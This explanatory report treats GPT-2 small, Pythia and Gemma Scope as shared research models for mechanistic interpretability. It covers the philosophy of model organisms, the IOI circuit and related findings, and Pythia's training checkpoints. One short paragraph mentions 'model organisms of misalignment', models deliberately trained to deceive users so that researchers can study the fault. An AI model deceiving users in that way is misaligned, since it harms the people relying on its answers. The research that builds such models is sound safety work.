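# GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma Scope as shared research models for interpretability

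## What is a model organism, and what would make a language model one?

A model organism is a species that biologists study intensively, in a standardized form and with shared resources, in the hope that what they learn will hold for other species. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* are the usual examples. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, seem to rely on a few language models in the same way. Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. This report covers three releases: GPT-2 small, the Pythia suite, and the Gemma models with a set of research tools called Gemma Scope. Researchers who study GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and writes badly by the standards of 2026, are rarely interested in it for its own sake. They hope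 that what they find will also be true of models that are harder to study or that they cannot access.

The comparison with biology may be limited, because the fly and the worm owe their place in science to more than popularity. Laboratory worms belong to a standard strain, which biologists call the "wild type" even though it is bred for research. As Ankeny and Leonelli explain in *Model Organisms* (2020), researchers produce such a strain by cross-breeding or genetic manipulation until it has the features they value and varies as little as possible from one generation to the next. Researchers elsewhere can then repeat an experiment on what is, for most purposes, the same animal. They get the strain from a stock center, which keeps, authenticates and distributes standardized strains, and they look up earlier findings in a database that the community maintains. Worm researchers also hold conferences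 about the worm and expect one another to share materials and data.

All this took time to build. Geneticists took up the fly early in the twentieth century to study heredity itself. It became a stand-in for other species only with the molecular biology of the 1950s and after, according to Michael Dietrich and Nedah Nemati's *Model Organisms* (2026) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rat became one sooner, helped by the Wistar Institute, which standardized it in 1906. The label "model organism" came later, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made it official around 2000 with a list that eventually grew to thirteen species. An internal NIH study later found that applications for work on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall. Biologists had good reason to claim the label for whatever species they studied, and many did.

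### Scope, target and repertoire

Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who study the history and philosophy of biology, want a stricter usage. They call any organism that researchers experiment on an experimental organism, and they reserve "model organism" for a small subclass, which they distinguish by representational scope and representational target. An organism's representational scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers mean to apply their results, which could be one other species, all mammals, or perhaps everything alive. Its representational target is the phenomenon that they use it to study. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) illustrates both terms with the frog. To study respiration (the target) in mammals (the scope), Marcello Malpighi examined frog lungs in the late 1600s because they were simpler than a mammal's but had a comparable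 basic structure.

A frog in that role is an experimental organism, since it serves one question within one or two disciplines. A model organism, on Ankeny and Leonelli's account, has both a wide scope and a wide target. Researchers working on the worm *C. elegans* identified genes that regulate programmed cell death, the orderly process by which an organism disposes of some of its own cells. Others then found corresponding genes in humans, and found the basic features of the process in plants as well as animals. Geneticists, physiologists and developmental biologists all studied the same worm, aiming to fit their results into one account of the whole animal. Dogs are hard to use this way because their large genome and long generations make genetic work slow. Ankeny and Leonelli do not count the dog as a model organism, though it is still good for studying behavior or disease.

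The third term, repertoire, covers the skills, materials, institutions and funding that together sustain research on an organism. Ankeny and Leonelli developed it from their histories of *C. elegans* and the thale cress *Arabidopsis*. They argue that working on such organisms would have lost much of its attraction without well-managed stock centers and databases, publicity from government funders, and regularly renewed arguments for the usefulness of these resources. Some widely used animals, such as axolotls and planarian flatworms, never acquired all of this, so Ankeny and Leonelli leave them off the list.

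Other philosophers explain the value of model organisms differently, and their accounts fit language models to different degrees. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie (2015) regard a laboratory organism as a specimen from a larger population. Researchers can generalize from the specimen because of background knowledge, much of it about common descent, and nobody has such knowledge about language models. Marcel Weber (2005) stresses controlled intervention, which lets researchers identify causes. This account suits language models very well, because an experimenter can change any number inside one and run it again. On a third view, from Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), the model consists of the parts of an organism that researchers select and interpret, and the organism itself is only a carrier. This fits interpretability closely, because a researcher who publishes a finding about GPT-2 small has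 usually selected a few dozen components at most and proposed an interpretation of what they do.

### Whether an artificial network can qualify

Scientists already test artificial agents with tasks designed for animals, such as tests of navigation or object permanence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Nemati doubt that such systems could count as model organisms. A model organism needs at least a scope (where its results can be expected to hold) and a target (what it represents), and they find both unclear for deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers. Animals belong to groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits the scope of a result, but networks have no such history in common with animals. People also only partly understand how networks work, which makes it hard to specify what they represent, and engineers have often built a given function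 differently from the way it works in the animal.

In a 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, which Dietrich and Nemati report, M. Hardalupas argued that deep networks are better classed as Krogh organisms, since nothing principled ties them to a definite class of organisms or phenomena. The name comes from the physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that for a large number of problems there will be some animal on which they can most conveniently be studied. Krogh and Christian Bohr used the tortoise to study lung function because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Physiologists chose the squid for its extremely thick nerve fiber, which made it much easier to control the voltage across the membrane, and not because it was a typical animal. Sara Green and her colleagues, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites,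 add that biologists tend not to standardize Krogh organisms or build lasting infrastructure around them, and usually do not generalize from them as they do from model organisms.

Some neuroscientists are more open to the idea. The paper *Deep Neural Networks* proposes such networks as "novel model systems" that can join the fly, the rodent and the monkey, partly because the experimenter has the complete wiring diagram. However, Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, report critics' worry that a network can match an animal on visual tasks and still explain little about the animal's brain. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) call deep networks "promising, albeit debated" candidates for models of brain function.

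All of these people are arguing about networks as models of minds, brains or animals. An interpretability researcher who studies GPT-2 small wants to learn about other language models, and that aim changes much of the objection. The researcher can at least name the intended scope easily, as either other models of the same design or all language models. Partial understanding of the mechanism is no longer a problem, because the mechanism is what the researcher is studying. Ankeny and Leonelli think that a laboratory organism is useful precisely because it combines features that researchers control with features they have yet to understand. The model being studied and the models it stands for also have similar origins, since companies build most language models by broadly similar methods.

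What survives is the point about ancestry, and it needs restating. When biologists found in 1983 that certain gene sequences in the fly, such as the homeobox, recur across the animal kingdom, they could explain it: these animals inherited the sequences from common ancestors. Two language models that different groups trained from scratch inherited nothing from each other. Each began as a set of random numbers, so a mechanism that turns up in both must have arisen twice. In biological terms the likeness would be a case of convergence, as with the wings of birds and bats, and not of common descent. The models do share a design, a training task and often a good deal of training text, and it seems plausible that similar pressures would produce similar mechanisms. But that is a conjecture, and somebody has to check it for each mechanism. (There is an exception. Developers make an instruction-tuned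 model, the kind that follows requests, by taking a base model that only predicts text and training it further. Such a model does descend from its base model, in about as literal a sense as one could ask for.)

Shared ancestry helped biologists less than the objection suggests. In the early years of model organism research, they had established few of the relationships between their species and the groups those species represented. Ankeny and Leonelli describe the assumption that processes would prove to be conserved as a "promissory note". Several of the classic species later turned out to be outliers within their taxonomic groups, and many fly and worm genes differ greatly in sequence from the corresponding mammalian genes. In *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, Kaplan (2025) complains that neuroscientists still choose animals mostly for cost, convenience and convention, which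 makes many of their studies a weak basis for extrapolation. He recommends closer attention to comparative data and to evolution. Interpretability researchers can follow only the advice about comparison, so they rely almost entirely on looking for the same mechanism in one model after another.

Hardalupas's classification also looks different when the subject is a particular release that many groups use, because there is little doubt that such a release is standardized. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* emphasizes that people who study artificial networks can all take apart the same "brain" and build on one another's results. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron, by contrast, soon loses access to it because probes come out and animals die, and colleagues working on other animals never had that neuron. So if GPT-2 small is a Krogh organism, it must be because researchers study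 too narrow a set of phenomena in it, or because the findings do not carry over to other models.

A highly standardized organism may, however, represent its targets less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes biomedical researchers who now expose laboratory mice to microbes again to make them more useful as models of human patients. The problem is more extreme with language models. A strain of worms still varies a little, but every copy of GPT-2 small is the same network from one training run, which makes it closer to a single worm than to a strain. If OpenAI had started that run from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, the weights would have been different, and the mechanisms might have been too.

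AI safety researchers also use the term "model organisms of misalignment" for models deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by deceiving users, so that others can study the fault and try out remedies. These models are more like a mouse bred to develop a disease than the standard laboratory worm. None of the three releases is a model organism in this sense.

### What an interpretability researcher does

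Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network between input and output, which, as Taylor and Kriegeskorte point out, nobody needs to look at for most practical purposes. The part of the field most relevant to the three releases is mechanistic interpretability. Its aim, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is "to understand neural networks through causal explanations". A causal explanation has to cover what would happen if some part of the network were different, not just whether that part is active when the network does a certain thing.

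Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model should continue with "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To do this, the network must somehow carry information about "keys" to the place where it predicts the next word.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here, each of the five words is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), which also encodes the token's position. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in a design called a transformer that all three releases use. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. At "cabinet", for example, a head computes how much weight to give each of the five tokens so far, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the vector at that position. It cannot use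 later tokens. A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately.

Each component adds its result to the vector without overwriting what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and a feed-forward network, so the vector at "cabinet" leaves the last layer as the sum of its starting value, 144 contributions from heads and 12 from feed-forward networks. After some rescaling, the model uses this total to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The score for "are" minus the score for "is" measures how well the model handles this prompt. Because the total is a sum, researchers can examine what each component added to this difference.

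Suppose one head, at the position of "cabinet", gives most of its attention weight to "keys". This suggests that the head matters, but it might be copying something irrelevant, or later layers might not use its output. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and measuring how the gap between the two scores changes. They often replace the head's output with its average over many texts instead of zero, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal use and could malfunction for that reason alone. If the gap shrinks, the head mattered for this prompt, but ablation does not show what the head was contributing.

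Activation patching gets closer to that. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and saves the head's output. Then she runs the first prompt again, replacing the head's output with the saved one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model favors "are" by 3 points on the first prompt and "is" by 2 points on the second, a difference of 5. If the swap reduces the first prompt's preference for "are" from 3 points to 0.5, that head accounts for half of the difference. The prompts differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so the head's output must depend on whether the noun is singular or plural. The choice of the second prompt also limits what the test can find. A head that signals that a verb is due would give much the same output on both prompts, so the swap would miss it.

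A researcher who repeats such tests on components across the network and the connections between them may find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that she claims carries out the task. For the cabinet prompt, the circuit might consist of an early component that marks "keys" as plural, a head that brings that mark to "cabinet", and a late component that raises the score for "are". Papers refer to heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so "head 9.9" is head 9 in layer 9. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behavior on the task remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness.

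An attention head may do several unrelated jobs, and a single number in the residual stream seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network, to rewrite the model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a learned set of often many thousands. At the token "keys", perhaps a few dozen latents are active, and the researcher tries to label each one by reading other passages in which it is active. One might respond to plural nouns and another to locks and doors. The researcher can then ablate or patch a latent just as she would a head. A latent is a product of the SAE's training, whereas "feature" usually means a concept that the model itself is thought to represent, and the two need not match.

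This work requires open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Many models now have open weights, but the three releases offered researchers different things beyond that. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI published in 2019, with about 124 million parameters. Pythia is a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI also published checkpoints, which are copies of each model's weights saved at many points during training. Gemma Scope is a large collection of trained SAEs that Google DeepMind first released in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

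## Why did circuit research settle on GPT-2 small?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 in *Better language models*, which focused mostly on the largest version, a 1.5-billion-parameter network that wrote more convincing text than its predecessors. Interpretability researchers adopted the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters (OpenAI first reported 117 million, then corrected it). Its 144 attention heads are few enough for a researcher to test every one.

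OpenAI published the weights but not the training text. According to the model card that Microsoft Azure reproduces, the company collected web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three "karma" (Reddit's measure of approval), then removed Wikipedia pages. The resulting dataset, WebText, was 40 gigabytes. Researchers who need ordinary text for GPT-2 small can use OpenWebText, an open imitation that others built later, but they cannot search WebText to check whether it contained the answer to a test question.

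### Reasons at the time and reasons in hindsight

Researchers settled on GPT-2 small partly because it takes little computing power to run. Its weights take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, and searching for a circuit involves running it many times. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, called the model's size "ideal for low-level study", especially with techniques that need a lot of computing power.

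The first team to find a large circuit in GPT-2 small, however, chose the model partly because it was big compared with the toy models that mechanistic interpretability still largely studied. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, they explained that they wanted to learn about the difficulties of larger models and hoped for evidence that interpreting such models "wasn't doomed". They chose indirect object identification as an easy task, because a behavior with discrete steps seemed more likely to depend on a few discrete components. They called this "streetlight interpretability", because they were looking where the light was good, and warned that their task was probably unrepresentative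 of the behaviors people would want to understand.

Software helped too. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. He had found good open tools for training and running models but very little for looking inside them, so he wrote a library inspired by Garcon, Anthropic's own tool. Researchers can use it to load a model, save any activation during a run, and edit or replace activations in the next run. Nanda wanted to make the time between an idea and a result as short as possible. He also pointed out that many open problems needed only a small model and a Colab notebook, which opens in a web browser and runs on Google's computers. The library was originally called EasyTransformer, and Wang and colleagues published their code in a Redwood repository of that name.

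All these reasons would apply about as well to any small open model. TransformerLens can be only part of the reason GPT-2 small became the standard. The first example in a later version of its instructions loads GPT-2 small, and its tutorial works through Wang and colleagues' task, but Hanna and colleagues studied the same model with a different library, rust-circuit.

Existing results gave researchers another reason to choose GPT-2 small, which some papers state explicitly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, reused Wang and colleagues' task because earlier work had already studied it in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the model partly to compare new findings with the existing literature. By then, a newcomer had good reason to pick GPT-2 small even if a better small model was available. Kaplan's complaint that neuroscientists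 choose animals for cost, convenience and convention fits this history well, with the three reasons applying in roughly that order.

### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

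The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects that were each a single token. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

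To find the responsible heads, they started at the output and worked backward. Ordinary activation patching was too imprecise for this, because changing one head's output also changes every later component that uses it. They therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct one to the final scores, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, in which no name is the obvious answer. One sweep tests 144 heads on more than 200 pairs of sentences, which takes tens of thousands of runs.

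The ablation results depended heavily on the text used to compute the replacement values. An early version of the work replaced each ablated head's output with its average over ordinary IOI sentences. Ablating the heads that detect the repeated name then seemed to have almost no effect. The average still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and this was enough to help the rest of the model. Averaging over sentences with three different names solved the problem.

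In the IOI circuit, duplicate token heads at the second "John" give most of their attention to the first "John" and pass on its position. A less direct route starts at "went", where previous token heads record that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" can then match the name to that record and attend to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads raise the score of B as the next token in a text of the form A B … A. In this circuit, their output seems instead to indicate the position of the first "John".

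S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) then act at the final token, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring the information about the repetition to the place where the model has to choose a name. What they add to the vector there steers later heads away from John. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether this signal identified John by name or by position, so they patched in outputs from sentences where one or both had changed. The logit difference came out at roughly

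2.31 × P + 0.99 × T,

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, so that it indicates Mary's place in the sentence. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary's. The formula was off by 7% of the normal logit difference on average. Position therefore counted for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

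Name mover heads, which also act at "to", copy an earlier name by attending to it and raising its score. Because of the S-inhibition heads, that name is usually "Mary". To check that name mover heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

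Two findings did not fit the simple procedure. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake increases the loss sharply in training. They also expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one part.

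| Class | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | point to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | use that record to find the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | steer later heads away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | raise the score of "Mary" |
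| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | copy names if the name movers fail |

That makes 26 heads, although the workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the total as 28. Some heads behave less neatly than the table implies. Wang and colleagues called 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because these heads spread their attention over several tokens, and backup head 11.2 tends to copy "John".

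### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the circuit, including one for faithfulness, in which they ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. It fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

A circuit can pass that test and still leave out a good deal. If a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, and either would be enough, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares how well each still performs. If the circuit is complete, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the whole model. The gap was small when Wang and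 colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads they could remove first so that removing this one too would make a difference. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low, since removing the least important ones changed the logit difference by about 1% of its original value of 3.56.

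They also compared their circuit with a simpler one, which left out the negative and backup heads and the fuzzy ones. This circuit, with half as many heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference and so was more faithful than the official version. It did worse on completeness when they removed heads at random or by class, and about equally badly in the worst case. Faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete account. (What such scores depend on is a dispute in itself, which a later section takes up.)

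The circuit also omits the feed-forward networks, which must contribute something to the task. Wang and colleagues left them intact in the main experiments and studied only the attention heads. Ablating any single feed-forward network after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

One of the researchers later tested the circuit more strictly, using causal scrubbing, and reported the result in the discussion below the companion post. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement should not matter. With the feed-forward networks unrestricted, the circuit kept 50% of the original logit difference. This fell to 22% when the researcher also restricted how heads inside the circuit could affect one another. The results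 varied widely from sentence to sentence, but both averages are far below 87%. The companion post recommends causal scrubbing as the more robust method.

*Interpretability in the Wild* is an unusually candid record of a result that became so well known, and it was still a considerable advance. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought the circuit it described was perhaps the third to be well understood in a real model. Wang and colleagues justified such narrow work by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology.

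### More findings in the same weights

Hanna and colleagues studied a different task in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They generated 10,000 such sentences, using 120 nouns for things with a duration and start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. For each sentence, they subtracted the total probability of the invalid two-digit endings from that of the valid ones. The average was 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

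Hanna and colleagues also used path patching, with replacement sentences in which the start year ended in 01. Their circuit has seven attention heads and the last four feed-forward networks. The heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the feed-forward networks raise the scores of later years. The last of these networks favors roughly the next fifty years. To check the circuit, they gave the rest of the model the 01 sentences, which should push it toward wrong answers. The circuit still reached 72.7%, which they put at 89.5% of the original. When only the circuit received the 01 sentences, the result was −36.6%.

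They also looked inside the second-to-last feed-forward network (layer 10, counting from zero). None of its 3,072 neurons can compute "greater than" alone, because each can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern of scores, but the ten most important together produce a rough version of it.

The circuit works on related prompts, such as a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", but it also produces wrong answers on some others. Given a prompt saying that a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and still favors numbers above 32. Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the feed-forward networks encode something like a general notion of order or a memorized table of which years follow which.

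Because both studies used the same weights, their lists of heads can be compared directly. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, induction heads in the IOI circuit, also belong to the greater-than circuit. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied sentences like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They found that head 9.1, also part of the greater-than circuit, was the only head to favor the correct next day over all other days for every day of the week. Head 6.9 copied the current day. When they ablated head 10.7, one of the two IOI heads that make "Mary" less likely, the model got better at naming the next day.

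So head 10.7 seemed to hurt performance in more than one task. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text from OpenWebText and concluded that it does copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", a token that has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also already appeared, so the head lowers that token's score too, even though "Mary" is correct. On this account, the head suppresses copying in general, and it seemed specific to names only because the IOI sentences are so narrow.

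The evidence came partly from the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what would happen if head 10.7 attended to only one token, and repeated this for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own score was among the ten that fell most. A similar calculation showed that when the model is about to predict a token, the head's attention favors that token over all others 95.7% of the time. Both calculations are idealized, since a real vector in the middle of the network carries information about much more than one token.

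To see how much of the head's behavior this explained, they ran the model with a cut-down version of it. The cut-down head could respond only to those earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting (the top 5%), and could only lower their scores. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, and compared this with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect altogether. If D is the average shift in each case, the share explained is

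1 − D(cut-down head) / D(ablated head).

This came to 76.9%, and to 88.1% where the head made the most difference to the model's predictions. These figures cover the whole range of text in OpenWebText, whereas the IOI and greater-than circuits describe behavior on a few sentence templates. McDougall and colleagues believed that no one had explained a component of a language model so comprehensively before.

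Copy suppression also explained some of what happened when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. When nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress, and the name's score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this "self-repair" to the two heads. The backup name movers instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. The paper explains only part of how they do this, and it does not settle why a model would develop copy suppression.

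Findings did accumulate in this case. McDougall and colleagues started from a head that others had located and partly described, and their explanation changed how researchers should read the earlier circuit. But the studies shared researchers as well as a model. Arthur Conmy was an author of both the IOI and the copy suppression papers and supervised the next-day study, and Alexandre Variengien worked on both IOI and greater-than. Some of this continuity might have arisen on any model this small circle chose.

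### The IOI account in 2026

In 2026 researchers were still using the published circuit, often as a test case for new methods. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the same task by looking for small sets of directions in the model's vectors, which it calls cores, rather than for heads. It looked for them at the second "John" and at the end of the sentence, then removed them and measured how well the model could still tell the right name from the wrong one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GPT-2 small scored 0.52 without the core at the second "John" and 0.83 without the one at the end. This agrees with Wang and colleagues about where the crucial information arises, even though the method didn't use their list of heads.

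Later work also supports the importance of the S-inhibition heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task by its own measure. Together, three of the four S-inhibition heads passed its threshold of 0.9, while no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. Wang and colleagues had already shown by patching that these four heads could reverse the model's choice. The new result doesn't rule out a role for the other heads, but it suggests that the choice between the two names depends heavily on a few heads, and that a list of 26 heads gives a poor idea of how unequal their importance is.

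Self-repair is the part of the account most open to revision. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablating the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as a matter of degree. A full swap with a second prompt reverses their signal and a half swap cancels it, so an ablation is one point on a scale. The paper tests swaps from a quarter to four times a full one, with 300 pairs of prompts at each step, and aims to predict how later heads respond across the whole range. If a head such as 10.7 always pushes against the name movers in proportion to their signal, its response to an ablation needs no special repair mechanism. That reading, reflected in the subtitle's phrase "the semblance of self-repair", would extend McDougall and colleagues' explanation of the negative heads, but it is less clear that it could explain the backup heads. The paper deliberately tests heads whose roles Wang and McDougall had established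 years earlier, so nobody could suspect it of choosing components to suit its theory.

It is also somewhat unclear how well GPT-2 small performs the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. The two figures may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues only checked whether the model scored "Mary" above "John", and a test that also counts other continuations as errors would be harder. But averaging over random names, as the original study did, does hide some failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post from 2024, ran the model on all 9 million sentences that the original names, places and objects allow with one ordering of the names. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, and for "Lisa" it did not perform the task at all.

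The IOI circuit is the best-documented result on GPT-2 small, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be repeating it from training data. This makes the circuit a poor test of whether a machine can do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) describes the circuit, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. The answer lists 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads, and both are in the published circuit, though 5.8 is one of the fuzzy ones. It credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

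## What did Pythia's saved checkpoints make it possible to study?

The IOI circuit describes GPT-2 small at the end of its training. OpenAI published only the final weights, so nobody can find out when the name mover heads formed or what text the model had processed by then. EleutherAI designed Pythia for questions like these. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, compared commonly used model families and found none that met all their conditions, which included public training data, a known training order and frequent checkpoints. GPT-2 had one checkpoint per model, and GPT-Neo had the most, with 30.

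### How the suite is built

The original suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its own collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. It saved 154 checkpoints in each of the 16 runs: one before training began, ten at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

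At each step, the model processes a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens in total, and the training program adjusts the weights. By step 65,000, the model has processed about 136 billion tokens, 45% of the 300 billion used in the full training run. This holds for all eight model sizes because they share one batch size.

Pythia's design lets researchers rule out some alternative explanations for their results. If a large Pythia model completes a factual statement correctly and a small one doesn't, different training data can't be the reason, because EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order. A difference between steps 10,000 and 20,000 can't come from a new random initialization, because both checkpoints belong to the same run. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the contents of every batch, so researchers can look up what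 text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. With GPT-2, researchers can compare four finished models of different sizes, but they can't rule out these explanations.

The two versions of the Pile let researchers check whether repeated documents caused a result. This comparison is less clean because the deduplicated version contains 207 billion tokens, and models trained on it start a second pass at around step 99,000. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, and models trained on it never reach the last tenth.

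The eight models also differ in more than size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model also has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one, 16 compared with 24.

Pythia-160M is the closest match to GPT-2 small, with the same number of layers and heads and vectors of the same length. But in each layer of GPT-2, the feed-forward network's input includes the attention heads' output, whereas in Pythia the heads and the feed-forward network work in parallel on the same input. Biderman and colleagues expected the parallel design to make the small models worse, but used it at every size for consistency. To their surprise, the models performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

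### The first three studies

Biderman and colleagues studied three questions that they could not have answered with earlier model families. The first was how pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. They returned four of the deduplicated models to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the remaining 7%, or about 10,000 steps, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The text and its order were otherwise the same, so the original run served as the control. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) this way.

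Biderman and colleagues measured bias with two existing tests, which they had to adapt because neither was meant for models of this kind. In WinoBias, the model has to choose "him" or "her" for someone in a given occupation, such as a librarian, and the score is the share of choices that match the stereotype. Retraining lowered the score at every size. The largest of the four models, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from mostly matching the stereotypes to mostly contradicting them. CrowS-Pairs tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to a milder version of it. Bias fell on this test too, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the researchers could not say whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable.

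The second study was about memorization. Several of the researchers expected models to memorize more of the text from late in training, because they would have had less time to absorb it into more general representations. To test this, they prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each training passage, and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. If a passage's place in training made no difference, memorized passages would be scattered at random, and the number k in any batch would follow a Poisson distribution,

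P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the average number per batch. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very well. That rules out a strong preference for early or late text, though a slight one might not show up in such a comparison. A developer who moves a sensitive passage to the beginning or end of training should therefore not expect the model to forget it. Biderman and colleagues still recommend putting such passages first, so that the developer can detect the problem before the run is over.

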